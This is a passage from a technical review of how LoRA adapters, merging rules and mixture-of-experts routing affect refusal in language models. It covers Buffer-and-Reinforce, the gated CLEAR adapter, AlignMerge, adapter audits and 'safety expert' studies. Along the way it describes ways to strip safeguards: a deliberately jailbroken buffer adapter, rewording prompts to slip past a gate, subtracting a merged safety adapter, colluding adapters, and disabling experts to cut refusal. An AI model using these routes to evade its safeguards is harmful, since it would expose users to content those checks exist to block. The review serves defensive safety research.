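AdapterFusion, which Pfeiffer and colleagues proposed in 2020, is an older way to combine finished adapters. It freezes a set of adapters and trains a small attention network that sets how much of each adapter's output to use at each layer. The set could include a safety adapter, but if the developer trains the attention network only on ordinary task data, nothing trains it to use that adapter when a request is harmful.

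Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak to Protect*, designed a combination specifically for safety. They consider a company that fine-tunes its model on customers' data, which may contain harmful examples. Their method, Buffer-and-Reinforce, works as follows:

1. The company trains a "buffer" adapter on 5,000 harmful requests with harmful answers. With this adapter attached, the model complies with most harmful requests.
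2. With the buffer still attached, the company trains a safety adapter to refuse those requests and to answer 5,000 harmless ones.
3. For each customer, the company attaches the buffer, freezes it and trains a new adapter on the customer's data.
4. The company removes the buffer and merges the safety adapter with the customer's adapter.

A model made harmful on purpose already complies with harmful requests, so it has little left to learn from a harmful example. Its error on the example is small, so the example barely changes the customer's adapter. The model still has as much to learn about the customer's task as before. In the early layers of Llama 3 8B, Ham and colleagues found that harmful examples and school mathematics both pushed the normal model away from safety. With the model temporarily jailbroken, both pushes were close to zero.

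The merge computes

W′ = W + ½(ΔWᵤ + (I − αQQᵀ)ΔWₛ),

where ΔWᵤ is the customer's update and ΔWₛ is the safety adapter's. The columns of Q are the output directions that the customer's adapter uses, and α sets how much of the safety update to remove along them. SafeAnchor removes safety directions from the task update. This method does the reverse, so the task has priority wherever the two compete.

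The table shows what each part contributes. The customer's data consisted of 1,000 examples, of which 90% were school mathematics and 10% were harmful. A classifier judged the responses to harmful prompts.

| Buffer during training | Safety adapter | Harmful responses (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 75.2 | 68.4 |
| No | Plain merge | 9.6 | 67.3 |
| No | Merge without shared directions | 21.8 | 56.6 |
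| Yes | None | 18.0 | 75.4 |
| Yes | Plain merge | 4.7 | 74.0 |
| Yes | Merge without shared directions | 8.4 | 77.5 |

Even without the buffer, the safety adapter reduced harmful responses from 75.2% to 9.6%. Some of that reduction may come from the merge itself, if it also halves the customer's adapter and so weakens what that adapter learned from the harmful examples. With the buffer, removing the shared directions raised mathematics accuracy by 3.5 points but increased harmful responses from 4.7% to 8.4%, so those directions affected both mathematics and safety.

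Without the buffer, removing them made both results worse than a plain merge. Ham and colleagues explain that the customer's adapter has in that case absorbed harmful behaviour, and the method protects it as if it were part of the task. A plain merge would be safer for adapters that a company downloads, because their publishers will not have trained them with the company's buffer.

One safety adapter served three tasks. The rate of harmful responses was 8.4% for mathematics, 10.2% for judging the sentiment of film reviews and 7.5% for sorting news articles. Even when the mathematics data contained no harmful examples, 33.0% of responses were harmful after ordinary training, compared with 8.7% after Buffer-and-Reinforce. Mixing safety examples into the customer's data did about as well, at 7.9%, while the rate with Safe LoRA's correction was 20.0%. Buffer-and-Reinforce had a much clearer advantage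 when a malicious customer supplied only harmful training data, with a rate of 8.8% compared with 74.0% for mixing in safety examples.

Preparing the buffer and the safety adapter took 30 minutes on one A100 processor, and each merge took 15 seconds. At that speed, a company that had kept its customers' adapters unmerged could train a new pair and repeat the merge for 100 customers in about 55 minutes, not counting the time needed to test all 100 results.

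Over-refusal is the main gap in this evidence. When Ham and colleagues trained the safety adapter only on refusals, the model refused everything, so they added harmless examples. They do not report in their main results how often the finished models refuse harmless requests, so milder over-refusal could remain.

### Adjusting the strength for each prompt

A gate can reduce over-refusal by weakening the safety adapter when a prompt looks harmless. *CLEAR* first runs the prompt through the model with the adapter off. It passes the internal states from three layers to a small network, which returns a risk score g between 0 and 1. The model then writes its whole answer with the adapter's update multiplied by g.

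Training teaches the gate to score harmful prompts above harmless ones by at least a margin m. For a pair with scores gₕ (harmful) and gₙ (harmless), part of the loss is

max(0, m − (gₕ − gₙ)).

With a margin of 0.5 and scores of 0.7 and 0.4, the loss is 0.2. It reaches zero once the scores are at least 0.5 apart. The adapter trains only on harmful prompts with safe answers, because the gate is supposed to keep it nearly off for everything else.

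The table compares this design with an adapter of the same kind that is always fully on, and with safety training that changes all the model's weights. The over-refusal rate comes from XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones.

| Model and safety training | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Mathematics (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none added | 32.3 | 2.8 | 75.1 | 66.8 |
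| Llama 3 8B, all weights | 2.0 | 10.8 | 66.3 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, adapter always on | 0.0 | 6.4 | 66.7 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, gated adapter | 0.5 | 4.8 | 73.5 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, none added | 9.5 | 4.8 | 46.5 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, all weights | 0.0 | 5.2 | 38.1 | 55.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, adapter always on | 1.0 | 4.4 | 38.2 | 54.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, gated adapter | 0.0 | 9.6 | 41.6 | 55.4 |

A gate does not reliably prevent a safety adapter's side effects. For Llama, the gate preserved most of the mathematical ability that the model lost with the always-on adapter, and it reduced over-refusal. For Gemma, the gate preserved less of that ability and doubled over-refusal from 4.8% to 9.6%, although the always-on adapter had not increased over-refusal.

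The general-knowledge scores suggest why. If g were zero, the model would be identical to the original and get the same score. Llama's score instead fell by about three points, slightly more than with the adapter always on, so the gate must have been partly open for ordinary exam questions.

Other measurements in *CLEAR* support this explanation. For Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the gate's AUROC rose with model size from 0.78 to 0.96, meaning that it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones more reliably in larger models. But its average scores for the two kinds of prompt differed by only 0.09 in the smallest model and 0.24 in the largest, so the adapter ran at fairly similar strengths on both. Attack success still fell to 2% or less for every size, which suggests that much of the protection came from the adapter itself and not from switching it on selectively. Over-refusal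 rose from 4.0% to 6.4% for the 7B model.

The main experiments with the gate did not include task adapters, which could change how much strength the safety adapter needs. In the simplified refusal score from earlier, the harmful request scored +1.0 on the base model and −0.3 with the coding adapter attached. If the safety adapter adds 1.5 at full strength, the score becomes

−0.3 + 1.5g,

so the system refuses only if g is above 0.2. A coding adapter that lowered the base score by 2.2 instead of 1.3 would raise this threshold to 0.8. A gate trained without task adapters has no way to take that into account.

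### Whether safety has its own directions

All these designs would work best if safety training and task training changed a model in separate directions. Mou et al. and Ponkshe et al. reached different conclusions about how separate the two are.

Mou and colleagues used singular value decomposition to compare a safety update with the original weights. This method breaks a matrix into pairs of input and output directions and gives each pair a strength. They took the eight strongest input directions of the original matrix and of the update, and calculated the similarity between every direction in one set and every direction in the other. In the matrices with the most overlap, the largest similarity was usually below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 when they trained all the weights.

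Orthogonal input directions could explain why a safety adapter does little damage. Let V₀ contain the main input directions of the original weights and V_Δ those of the safety update. If an internal state h consists mostly of directions in V₀, and

V_Δᵀ V₀ ≈ 0,

then the safety update changes the layer's output very little. In effect, the adapter would respond mainly to unusual inputs. The measurements fit this account, since LoRA safety training changed the internal states for harmless prompts less than full training did, and changed those for jailbreaks more.

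For Llama 3.1 8B, the adapter reduced attack success on one jailbreak test from 18.3% to 0.5%, while the model's general-knowledge score fell from 54.5% to 53.5% and its mathematics score from 45.8% to 45.6%. Mistral 7B's general-knowledge score fell further, from 56.8% to 53.4%. In another experiment, the researchers divided 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and added safety training in three rounds. The success rate of attacks on Llama fell after every round, reaching 1.5% after the third, and the model's general-knowledge score stayed within about a point of the original.

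The similarity measurement is weaker evidence of separation than it looks. Eight directions are a tiny part of a space with thousands of dimensions, where even random directions are nearly orthogonal. A similarity below 0.1 therefore shows that the adapter's changes lie largely outside the strongest directions of the original weights, but not that safety is stored in a separate region. The comparison with full training is more informative, because similarities above 0.4 are far larger than chance would produce.

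Ponkshe and colleagues found the main directions in which an aligned model differed from its pre-trained version. They then trained the aligned model on either mathematics or harmful examples and kept only the part of the new update that lay in those directions. This part was no larger than what the same number of random directions would have kept, but it had a stronger effect, making the mathematics update more useful and the harmful update more harmful. Directions from training on safety alone gave the same result.

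The researchers also tried to remove harm from an update trained on 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. This training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B from 74% to 81%, and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. As they removed more of the update along the alignment directions, accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and lowered accuracy less. This is a problem for methods such as Safe LoRA, which use alignment directions to decide what to keep.

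Comparing the updates directly also gave no sign of a separate safety region. Mathematics updates overlapped more with harmful updates than alignment updates did. In models trained on safety alone, the largest overlap was between the mathematics and safety updates.

Both sets of measurements can be right, since updates that are orthogonal to the original weights can still overlap with each other. Mou and colleagues also asked whether a developer can add safety without losing ability, while Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether a developer can find and protect the safety already in a model. Adding safety could be easy even if finding and protecting existing safety is impossible, because many directions are available for a new adapter. Neither result supports the stronger claim that safety occupies a region that other training doesn't change.

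The merging experiments also suggest that the safety and customer updates partly overlap. In Buffer-and-Reinforce, removing the customer's directions from the safety adapter made the model less safe but better at mathematics. The removal would have had no effect if the two updates were fully separate, and would have destroyed most of the protection if they were inseparable. A more direct test would be to train safety and task adapters separately on the same model, measure their overlap and check whether it predicts how much refusal each task adapter removes.

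Researchers have also not settled how much an always-on safety adapter reduces a model's performance on other tasks. In *CLEAR*, it lowered Llama 3 8B's mathematics score by more than eight points, but the closely related model that Mou and colleagues tested lost almost nothing. The two studies used different safety data and mathematics tests. If the small loss Mou and colleagues found holds more widely, a developer has little reason to accept the risks of a gate.

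### When the safety adapter is off

A separate safety adapter is easy to replace but also easy to leave off by mistake. A configuration error might load the coding adapter without it, and the system would otherwise appear to work normally. In the Qwen2.5 7B model that Mou and colleagues tested, omitting the safety adapter would raise attack success from 7.8% back to 40.1%. The rate could be even higher if the coding adapter had also weakened the base model's own refusals.

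Adding the safety adapter permanently to W prevents this mistake, but anyone who also has the adapter's file can subtract it. Buffer-and-Reinforce adds another risk because its buffer is a ready-made jailbreak. With the buffer attached, the model gave harmful responses to 88.2% of test prompts. Ham and colleagues therefore recommend that the provider keep the buffer under secure control.

A user could turn off the protection without changing any files by rewording a request until the gate gives it a low score, and *CLEAR* acknowledges that such prompts can bypass the adapter. Because the gate scores only the prompt, it also cannot respond if an answer becomes harmful while the model is writing it. In the paper's tests, attacks that directly altered the model's internal states succeeded in at most 18.4% of cases against the gated model, compared with up to 54.0% against the always-on adapter.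 But those attacks require access to the model's internals, so the results do not show how well the gate resists a user who can only change the wording.

A developer could limit the damage by setting a minimum value for g. In the simplified example with the coding adapter, a minimum of 0.3 would give a score of −0.3 + 0.45 = +0.15, so the system would refuse even if the gate missed the request entirely. But the safety adapter would then run at 30% strength or more on every harmless prompt, which would bring back some of the over-refusal and lost ability that the gate was meant to avoid.

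## What merging adapters does to safety

Developers often want to use several task adapters at once. A company might combine its medical and legal adapters to answer questions about malpractice, or merge all its adapters into the model so that it no longer has to load them separately. The merged model may comply with requests that the base model would refuse with any single adapter attached.

### Merging rules

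The simplest rule, task arithmetic, adds the adapters' updates together:

W′ = W + λ(ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + … + ΔWₙ)

Here ΔWᵢ = BᵢAᵢ is the update from adapter i, and λ sets a common strength. With λ = 1, every adapter acts at full strength. A weighted average instead computes

W′ = W + w₁ΔW₁ + w₂ΔW₂ + … + wₙΔWₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1.

Averaging with equal weights is the same as summing with λ = 1/n, so averaging four adapters applies each at a quarter of its strength. Both rules also work for whole models, where ΔWᵢ is the difference between a fine-tuned model and the model it started from.

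Adapters can also push the same weight in opposite directions. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, proposed a rule that resolves these conflicts:

1. In each adapter, keep the largest changes (20% of them in the standard recipe) and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and record whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the changes that have the same sign as the total, multiply by λ and add the result to W.

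Suppose three adapters change one weight by +0.9, −0.5 and −0.3, and all three changes survive the first step. Their sum is +0.1 and their average is about +0.03. Because the sum is positive, TIES keeps only the positive change, so with λ = 1 the weight moves by the full +0.9. If that change came from an adapter that weakens refusal, TIES would keep it and discard the two that oppose it. The rule was designed to protect task performance and cannot identify which changes matter for safety.

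A merged update can also have too high a rank to store as an ordinary adapter. Adding four rank-8 adapters can produce an update of rank 32, so a developer who wants a single rank-8 adapter has to discard some of it, usually by keeping only the eight strongest directions. In *Compress then Merge*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that this disproportionately damages adapters with small updates. They measured task accuracy, but a safety adapter that makes small changes could be damaged in the same way.

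### Combining adapters for each input

A permanent merge produces one set of weights for every request. Some systems instead keep the adapters separate and combine their outputs while the model is running. Within one linear layer, the two approaches are mathematically equivalent if the weights are the same:

w₁(ΔW₁h) + w₂(ΔW₂h) = (w₁ΔW₁ + w₂ΔW₂)h

In practice, the difference is that a running system can weight the adapters differently for each input. *LoRA on the Go* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes LoGo, a method that does this without training a router. LoGo passes the input through the model once with every adapter attached and scores each adapter by how strongly it responds, measured for example by the size of its output in the last block of layers. It then keeps the adapters with the highest scores and weights each in proportion to its score. In the main experiments, LoGo chose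 20 adapters from a pool of 260.

If a developer added a safety adapter to the pool, it would be active only for inputs where it ranked among the top 20. Even then, it would share the total weight with 19 others, so if all 20 had equal scores, each would run at 5% of its strength. A safety adapter that adds 1.5 to the simplified refusal score at full strength would then add only 0.075. Lee and colleagues tested LoGo on tasks such as reasoning, translation and question answering, which do not show how it affects refusal.

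### Two adapters that are safe separately

A model with two merged adapters can comply with a harmful request that it would refuse with either adapter alone. In the example of training on one domain after another, each of the two adapters lowers a harmful request's refusal score by 0.6. Training the adapters separately and then adding them together has the same effect as training them in sequence.

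| Adapters in use | Effect on the score | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +1.0 | Refuses |
| First only | −0.6 | +0.4 | Refuses |
| Second only | −0.6 | +0.4 | Refuses |
| Both, added | −1.2 | −0.2 | Complies |
| Both, averaged | −0.6 | +0.4 | Refuses |

Each adapter passes a safety test on this request when used alone, but adding them together produces a model that fails it. The two adapters could come from publishers who don't know about each other.

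Scaling down the sum of the adapters by a factor λ can preserve refusal, but λ has to be smaller when more adapters are merged. With two adapters, the model refuses if the score, 1.0 − 1.2λ, is above zero, so λ has to be below 0.83. Halving the sum is therefore enough for two such adapters but not for four, because the score is then 1.0 − 0.5 × 2.4 = −0.2.

Averaging looks safer in this example, and it would be in a purely linear model. In such a model, the average's score lies between the lowest and highest scores of the separate adapters, so it stays above zero if all of theirs are. Real models are not linear, so averaging does not guarantee this.

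Averaging has a different weakness if refusal depends on one of the adapters. Suppose that a disguised request scores −0.5 on the base model, and that a safety adapter raises this to +1.0. If a developer averages the safety adapter with three task adapters that have no effect on the score, the result is

−0.5 + 1.5/4 = −0.125

and the model complies. None of the task adapters weakened refusal, but averaging left the safety adapter with only a quarter of its strength. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) warns of this dilution and recommends reporting how well the worst-affected ability survives a merge as well as the average. Dilution may also explain some of the refusals that *LoRI*'s safety adapter lost in a merge.

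Testing adapters one at a time therefore cannot certify their combinations, and there are soon too many combinations to test. With 20 adapters, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The number of groups with at least two adapters is

2²⁰ − 20 − 1 = 1,048,555.

*You Snooze, You Lose* used 1,760 prompts per configuration. At that rate, testing every pair of adapters would take 334,400 responses, and testing every group would take about 1.8 billion. These totals assume that each adapter is tested at only one strength. LoGo's pool allows about 4 × 10²⁹ different sets of 20 adapters, and the weights within each set also vary with the input.

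A company that makes one permanent merge avoids most of this problem because it has only one new model to test. But it has to repeat the test whenever it adds an adapter, removes one or changes a weight.

### Measurements of merged models

Early work on merging and safety concentrated on merges that include an unsafe model. In 2024, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues tested several popular merging methods in *Model merging and safety alignment: one bad model spoils the bunch* and found that they passed on misalignment along with expertise. The researchers proposed generating synthetic safety data and using it, together with data from the expert models' domains, to guide the merge.

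Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *When Skills Meet Safety* that the effect of merging on safety depends on both the added skill and the model that receives it. They merged each of three chat models with either a harmless mathematics adapter or a model whose refusals had been removed. They used four merging rules and five strengths to produce 120 merged models, then tested each on 400 harmful prompts. They counted an attack as successful only if two judges both considered the response harmful.

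Before merging, the attack success rate was 20% for Qwen2.5 7B, 17% for Llama 3.1 8B and 48% for Mistral 7B. Merging in the model without refusals raised it to as much as 61% for Qwen and 54% for Llama, and stronger merges raised it more. Merging in the mathematics adapter lowered the rate for Qwen and Llama, to as low as 9% and 7%. Ma and colleagues attribute most of that drop to the way the judges scored copyright requests, so it probably does not mean that mathematics made the models safer. Mistral, which started with the weakest refusals, became less safe with either merge, and its rate rose to between 51% and 65%.

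The choice of merging rule changed these rates by at most 3.5 percentage points, but each merge added only one skill. TIES differs from a sum mainly in how it handles conflicts between adapters, and with one adapter there are none. The rule may therefore still matter when a developer merges several adapters. The experiments also don't test whether two harmless skills would be unsafe together.

Refusal of a fixed set of prompts was also a poor predictor of how well a model resisted an attacker who adapted the prompts to it. Merged versions of Qwen and Llama looked equally safe on the fixed prompts, but the merged Qwen was much more vulnerable to adapted ones. The unmerged Qwen had the same weakness, so merging did not cause it.

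Merging can also make a model safer. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) found that averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduced the loss of safety. For a single adapter, averaging the two equally is the same as running the adapter at half strength. The coding adapter from the earlier example would then lower the refusal score by 0.65 instead of 1.3, leaving it at +0.35, so the model would refuse. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* reports large safety improvements from merging medical and financial versions of Llama 3 with the weight changes from alignment training.

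A merge's effect on safety depends on the other model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged instruction-tuned models with their pre-trained versions, which had little safety training. Scores on a test of toxic text got worse as the pre-trained version's share grew, then levelled off near that version's score. The paper argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the pre-trained model alone. This is plausible for an average of two models, since the merged weights lie between theirs, but it would not hold for a sum of several adapters, which can move the weights further from the starting model than any one adapter does.

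### Merging under a safety constraint

Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, make safety part of the merging rule. Their method, AlignMerge, starts from an aligned model and looks for a change δ that stays close to the changes Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on that would produce each expert model. In simplified form, it minimises

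Σ wₖ‖δ − Δₖ‖² + a‖Pδ‖² + b[max(0, S_min − S)]².

The first term pulls the merged model towards the experts. The second penalises movement in the directions, selected by P, that most affect the model's responses to safety prompts. Both terms use Fisher information, which SafeAnchor also uses, to give more weight to sensitive directions. The numbers a and b set the weight of the safety terms.

To see what the penalty does, take one safety direction in which the experts' average change is 0.5. If a change in that direction costs four times as much in the second term as in the first, the method minimises

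(δ − 0.5)² + 4δ².

Setting the derivative to zero gives δ = 0.1, so the merged model keeps only a fifth of the experts' average change of 0.5. It would keep all of that change in a direction that P does not select.

The third term sets a safety budget by penalising any merge whose score S falls below a minimum, S_min. S measures how clearly the model's internal states separate safe from unsafe behaviour. If the aligned model scores 0.90 and the merged model is meant to keep 95% of that, S_min is 0.855. A merge that scores 0.87 incurs no penalty, while one that scores 0.84 incurs a penalty of b × 0.015², or 0.000225b. A merge can still score below S_min if it is useful enough to outweigh the penalty.

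The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. Roy and colleagues merged a safety-trained version with specialised experts and measured how often the models produced toxic responses.

| Model | Toxic responses (%) | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned starting model | 18.4 | 73.5 |
| Safety-trained version | 6.1 | 69.2 |
| First expert | 25.8 | 79.1 |
| Second expert | 24.1 | 80.3 |
| Plain average | 22.7 | 78.4 |
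| TIES | 17.6 | 78.2 |
| SafeMERGE | 11.8 | 77.4 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3 | 79.6 |
| AlignMerge without the direction penalty | 14.7 | 79.1 |
| AlignMerge without the budget | 13.9 | 79.0 |

Plain averaging lost most of the benefit of the safety-trained version. The merged model gave toxic responses 22.7% of the time, whereas the average of the separate rates for that version and the two experts would be 18.7% if the merge weighted all three equally. AlignMerge came close to the safety-trained version's rate while keeping nearly all of the experts' reasoning ability. Removing either of its two safety terms raised the rate by more than five percentage points. Results were similar across four other model families, averaging 23.4% toxic responses for plain averaging and 8.9% for AlignMerge.

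Some of AlignMerge's advantage may come simply from giving experts with better safety scores more weight in the merge, which would reduce toxicity even without the other two terms. AlignMerge still violated its budget 3.2% of the time, compared with 27.6% for plain averaging. The experiments measured toxic responses, which are not the same as failures to refuse. Roy and colleagues suggest that the same formula could combine LoRA adapters, including safety adapters, but the experiments merged only whole models and did not test this.

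Other safety-aware merges have involved a similar compromise. Ham and colleagues found that some general merging rules led to slightly fewer harmful responses than Buffer-and-Reinforce's own rule but lost more task accuracy.

In the AlignMerge results, both experts produced more toxic responses than the aligned starting model, and their plain average produced slightly fewer than either expert. The results therefore do not show that merging safe models can produce an unsafe one. Roy and colleagues cite Hammoud and colleagues as evidence that individually safe models can produce a misaligned merge, but in their abstract Hammoud and colleagues make only the narrower claim that merging passes misalignment on. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) provides more direct evidence, reporting that adapters that appear harmless separately can make a model unsafe when merged.

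### Checking adapters before a merge

Some problems are detectable before anyone merges anything. *Audit Before You Merge* proposes two checks for public adapters. The first compares the base model named in an adapter's configuration file with the model that will receive it. The second measures the overall size of the adapter's update:

size = √(‖ΔW₁‖² + ‖ΔW₂‖² + …),

where the sum runs over the layers that the adapter changes. The adapter fails if the result is below 1.

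The researchers applied these checks to six adapters advertised for Llama 3.1 8B, and two failed. One, listed as a coding adapter, had a size of 0.02 and did almost nothing. The other was trained for Llama 3, although its public page described it as compatible with Llama 3.1. The table shows the effect of adding each failed adapter to a merge of the four that passed.

| Adapters added to the model | School mathematics (%) | Programming (%) |
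|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 62.8 |
| Four that passed | 61.5 | 47.6 |
| Four plus the near-empty adapter | 61.2 | 47.6 |
| Four plus the adapter for Llama 3 | 38.1 | 40.9 |

The adapter for the wrong version caused most of the damage in mathematics. The mismatch was visible only in the configuration file, because on ten short prompts the adapter changed the model's predictions about as much as a normal adapter did. The near-empty adapter was harmless here, but a safety adapter with the same defect would leave a system unprotected while still appearing in its list of loaded adapters.

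Even the four sound adapters lowered mathematics accuracy by 10.5 points when added at full strength in the main experiment. Halving the sum of the adapters restored mathematics to within 0.2 points of the original, but programming recovered only partly, from 44.5% to 56.1%. The adapters' separate effects on mathematics were −2.2, −4.7, −5.3 and +1.6 points. These total −10.6, very close to the merged model's loss, as expected if the effects simply add, although the match could be a coincidence. Nobody has published the same comparison for refusal.

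The study measured only task scores, mainly in mathematics and programming, so it does not show how these merges affected safety. It treats adapters with backdoors or jailbreaks as a separate problem. An adapter trained to remove refusal could list the correct base model, have a normal size and pass both checks.

Ma and colleagues propose a check for that kind of adapter. They compare a chat model with a version modified to stop refusing, and use the difference to estimate which directions in the weights matter for refusal. If a new update overlaps heavily with those directions, it may also remove refusal. The check distinguished updates that remove refusal from updates that add ordinary skills, but only when the removal used the same technique as the reference model. It can miss damage in other directions, which is a serious limitation because Ponkshe and colleagues found no linear subspace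 that isolated safety. Ma and colleagues recommend using the check to decide which merges to test first, not as a replacement for testing.

Tests on single adapters are more useful if they measure how much each adapter weakens refusal, not just whether the model still refuses. In the simplified example, suppose the system never adds more than five adapters at full strength. If each adapter must lower the score by less than 0.2 to pass, five together cannot bring a request that starts at +1.0 below zero. Both adapters in the example would fail this stricter test. Real models do not have one additive score, so the developer would still need to test the merged model.

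If a system combines adapters while running, the developer could also limit it to approved combinations. Testing ten combinations on 1,760 prompts each would require 17,600 responses, which is manageable. But the system would lose much of the flexibility that makes choosing adapters for each input attractive.

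## Whether refusal depends on particular experts

A developer who merges adapters usually knows what each one is for. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, nobody assigns the experts their roles, so researchers look for the ones that matter for refusal by recording which experts run and by switching some of them off. Some conclude that MoE models have "safety experts", but this could mean any of the following:

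- The router sends harmful requests to special experts that process little else (separate routing).
- A few experts matter far more for refusal than the rest (concentration).
- Many parts of the model produce refusal together, including attention, the step in which each token takes in information from earlier ones (joint production).

Evidence for separate routing, concentration or joint production does not establish the other two. Suppose a user asks how to make a toxic gas, and the router selects the same experts it uses for any chemistry question. The request is then not routed separately. Refusal is still concentrated if those few experts produce much of it, and it is jointly produced if attention also contributes.

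### Disabling a few experts

The best-known evidence for concentration comes from Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEX*. They gave MoE models plain harmful requests and disguised versions of the same requests, for example reworded or set in a different context. For each kind of prompt, they measured how often each expert ran:

p(e) = tokens that expert e processed ÷ all tokens

They repeated this on several random samples of prompts and kept the experts that ranked among the most used in every sample. They then took the list for plain requests and removed every expert that was also on the list for disguised requests. Models refuse disguised requests less often, so an expert used heavily only for the plain versions might be one that causes refusal.

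To test this, Lai and colleagues prevented the router from selecting the remaining experts, so it used others instead. The table shows the refusal rates reported in *SAFEX*. The last column is for disguised requests with every expert available.

| Model | Experts disabled | Refusal before (%) | Refusal after (%) | Disguised requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6 | 71.6 | 45.2 |
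| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4 | 65.0 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2 | 64.4 | 52.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 256 | 70.8 | 51.2 | 47.0 |

In Qwen3, disabling 12 experts, or 0.2% of the total, lowered the refusal rate by 22 percentage points. The 0.2% figure understates how much the model uses these experts, because most experts are idle for any given token and these 12 came from the most used. Qwen3 runs eight experts in each of 48 layers, or 384 per token. If each of the 12 normally ran on 40% of tokens, they would account for about five of those 384, or 1.3%, which is still a small share for such a large effect.

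However, the models still refused at 72% to 76% of their original rates, with Qwen3 at 76%. Some of the remaining refusal may come from shared experts, which two of the models have and which the router cannot turn off.

The drop also doesn't mean that the 12 experts contain 22% or more of the model's refusal, because a small contribution can change many responses if many requests are close to the threshold. Suppose that together the experts add 0.3 to the simplified refusal score, described in earlier sections, of every harmful request. Without them, a request that scored +0.2 falls to −0.1 and the model complies, while one that scored +1.0 falls to +0.7 and the model still refuses.

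It is also unclear whether the disabled experts have anything to do with harm. Lai and colleagues recorded which experts ran on harmless prompts, and found a pattern similar to the one for plain harmful prompts, but they didn't use this in choosing which experts to disable. In Mixtral, six of the ten experts used most on plain harmful prompts were also among the ten used most on harmless ones. Only two were among the ten used most on disguised prompts. Removing those two leaves eight experts, of which five are also on the harmless list. An expert that helps with any short, direct question could pass this selection, because disguised requests are often longer and more elaborate. (Lai and colleagues disabled only two experts in Mixtral, so the overlap for those two could be higher or lower.)

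Disabling a general-purpose expert might lower the refusal rate simply by making the model worse, since a nonsensical answer does not count as a refusal. The preprint reports refusal rates for the altered models but not how well they handled ordinary tasks.

Lai and colleagues also argue that MoE models are more vulnerable to disguised requests than dense models, which have no separate experts. Disguising requests lowered the refusal rate by 48.4 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 27.8 points in the dense Qwen3-32B. But the MoE model uses 3.3 billion parameters for each token, about a tenth as many as the dense one. The difference could therefore come from the MoE model's smaller amount of computation rather than from storing refusal in a few experts.

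### Comparisons with other experts

The preprint does not report a basic control, which would be to disable 12 random experts and measure how far refusal falls. It uses random experts only in a separate test of how well simple classifiers could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones using an expert's output. Classifiers did better with experts that were frequently active on both plain and disguised harmful prompts than with five randomly chosen experts nearby. Conference slides by Lai and colleagues also mention random experts only for this test. The result shows that some experts' outputs contain more information about harm than others, but it does not show that the model needs those experts to refuse.

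One comparison in the preprint suggests that it matters which experts are disabled. Without the repeated sampling, the selection method picked a different group of 15 experts in Qwen3. Disabling them lowered the refusal rate only from 93.6% to 86.6%, a smaller drop than disabling the original 12 caused. The comparison also shows that the headline result depends heavily on the details of the selection method.

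In *Mixture of Tunable Experts*, Dahlke, Klagges and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 14,848 routed experts, 756 questions about what had happened at various times and places. They identified the experts that ran more often on questions the model refused than on the rest. With the top ten disabled, R1 answered about 40% of the questions it had previously refused, compared with about 9% when ten random experts were disabled as a control. Disabling the selected experts also reversed 52% of the refusals in a separate set of 1,360 prompts on sensitive topics, without lowering the model's score on a test of conversation.

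This is better evidence that refusal is concentrated in particular experts, but it concerns a different kind of refusal. The most distinct group of refused questions was about certain places and events in China and did not ask for help with causing harm. Some of the selected experts might respond to the subject of those questions rather than to the decision to refuse.

The random control was also weak. R1 routes each token to eight of 256 experts in each layer, so an average expert runs on about 3% of tokens. The experts chosen for disabling probably ran much more often than that on the refused questions, so disabling them would disturb the model more than disabling random experts. A stricter control would disable other, equally active experts in the same layers.

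*MASCing* (2026) includes a control closer to this. Its method changes a model's behaviour by raising or lowering the router's preference for particular experts. In the version intended to make models safer, the researchers moved the same adjustments to other experts in the same layers. The success rate was then lower than with no adjustment, on both of the models they tested. The benefit therefore came from adjusting the right experts, not just from disturbing the router. But those experts are not necessarily the ones the model normally uses to refuse.

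Researchers also disagree about which experts to call safety-critical. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, give each expert a score:

Δ(e) = how often e runs on disguised requests that succeed − how often e runs on the plain requests that the model refuses

Liang and colleagues treat an expert as safety-critical if its Δ is above a threshold. If an expert runs on 40% of plain requests and 10% of disguised ones, Lai and colleagues might identify it as an expert that controls refusal. Liang and colleagues would leave it out, because its Δ is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. They look for experts that are active when refusal fails and therefore need further training, which is nearly the opposite of what Lai and colleagues look for. Two studies of the same model could therefore publish lists of safety-critical experts with no overlap, and both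 could be right by their own definitions.

### What changes the router's selection

If routing is separate, the router should select noticeably different experts when a request is harmful or when the model refuses it. In *RASET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with three comparisons, each including a control that measured how much routing varies for other reasons.

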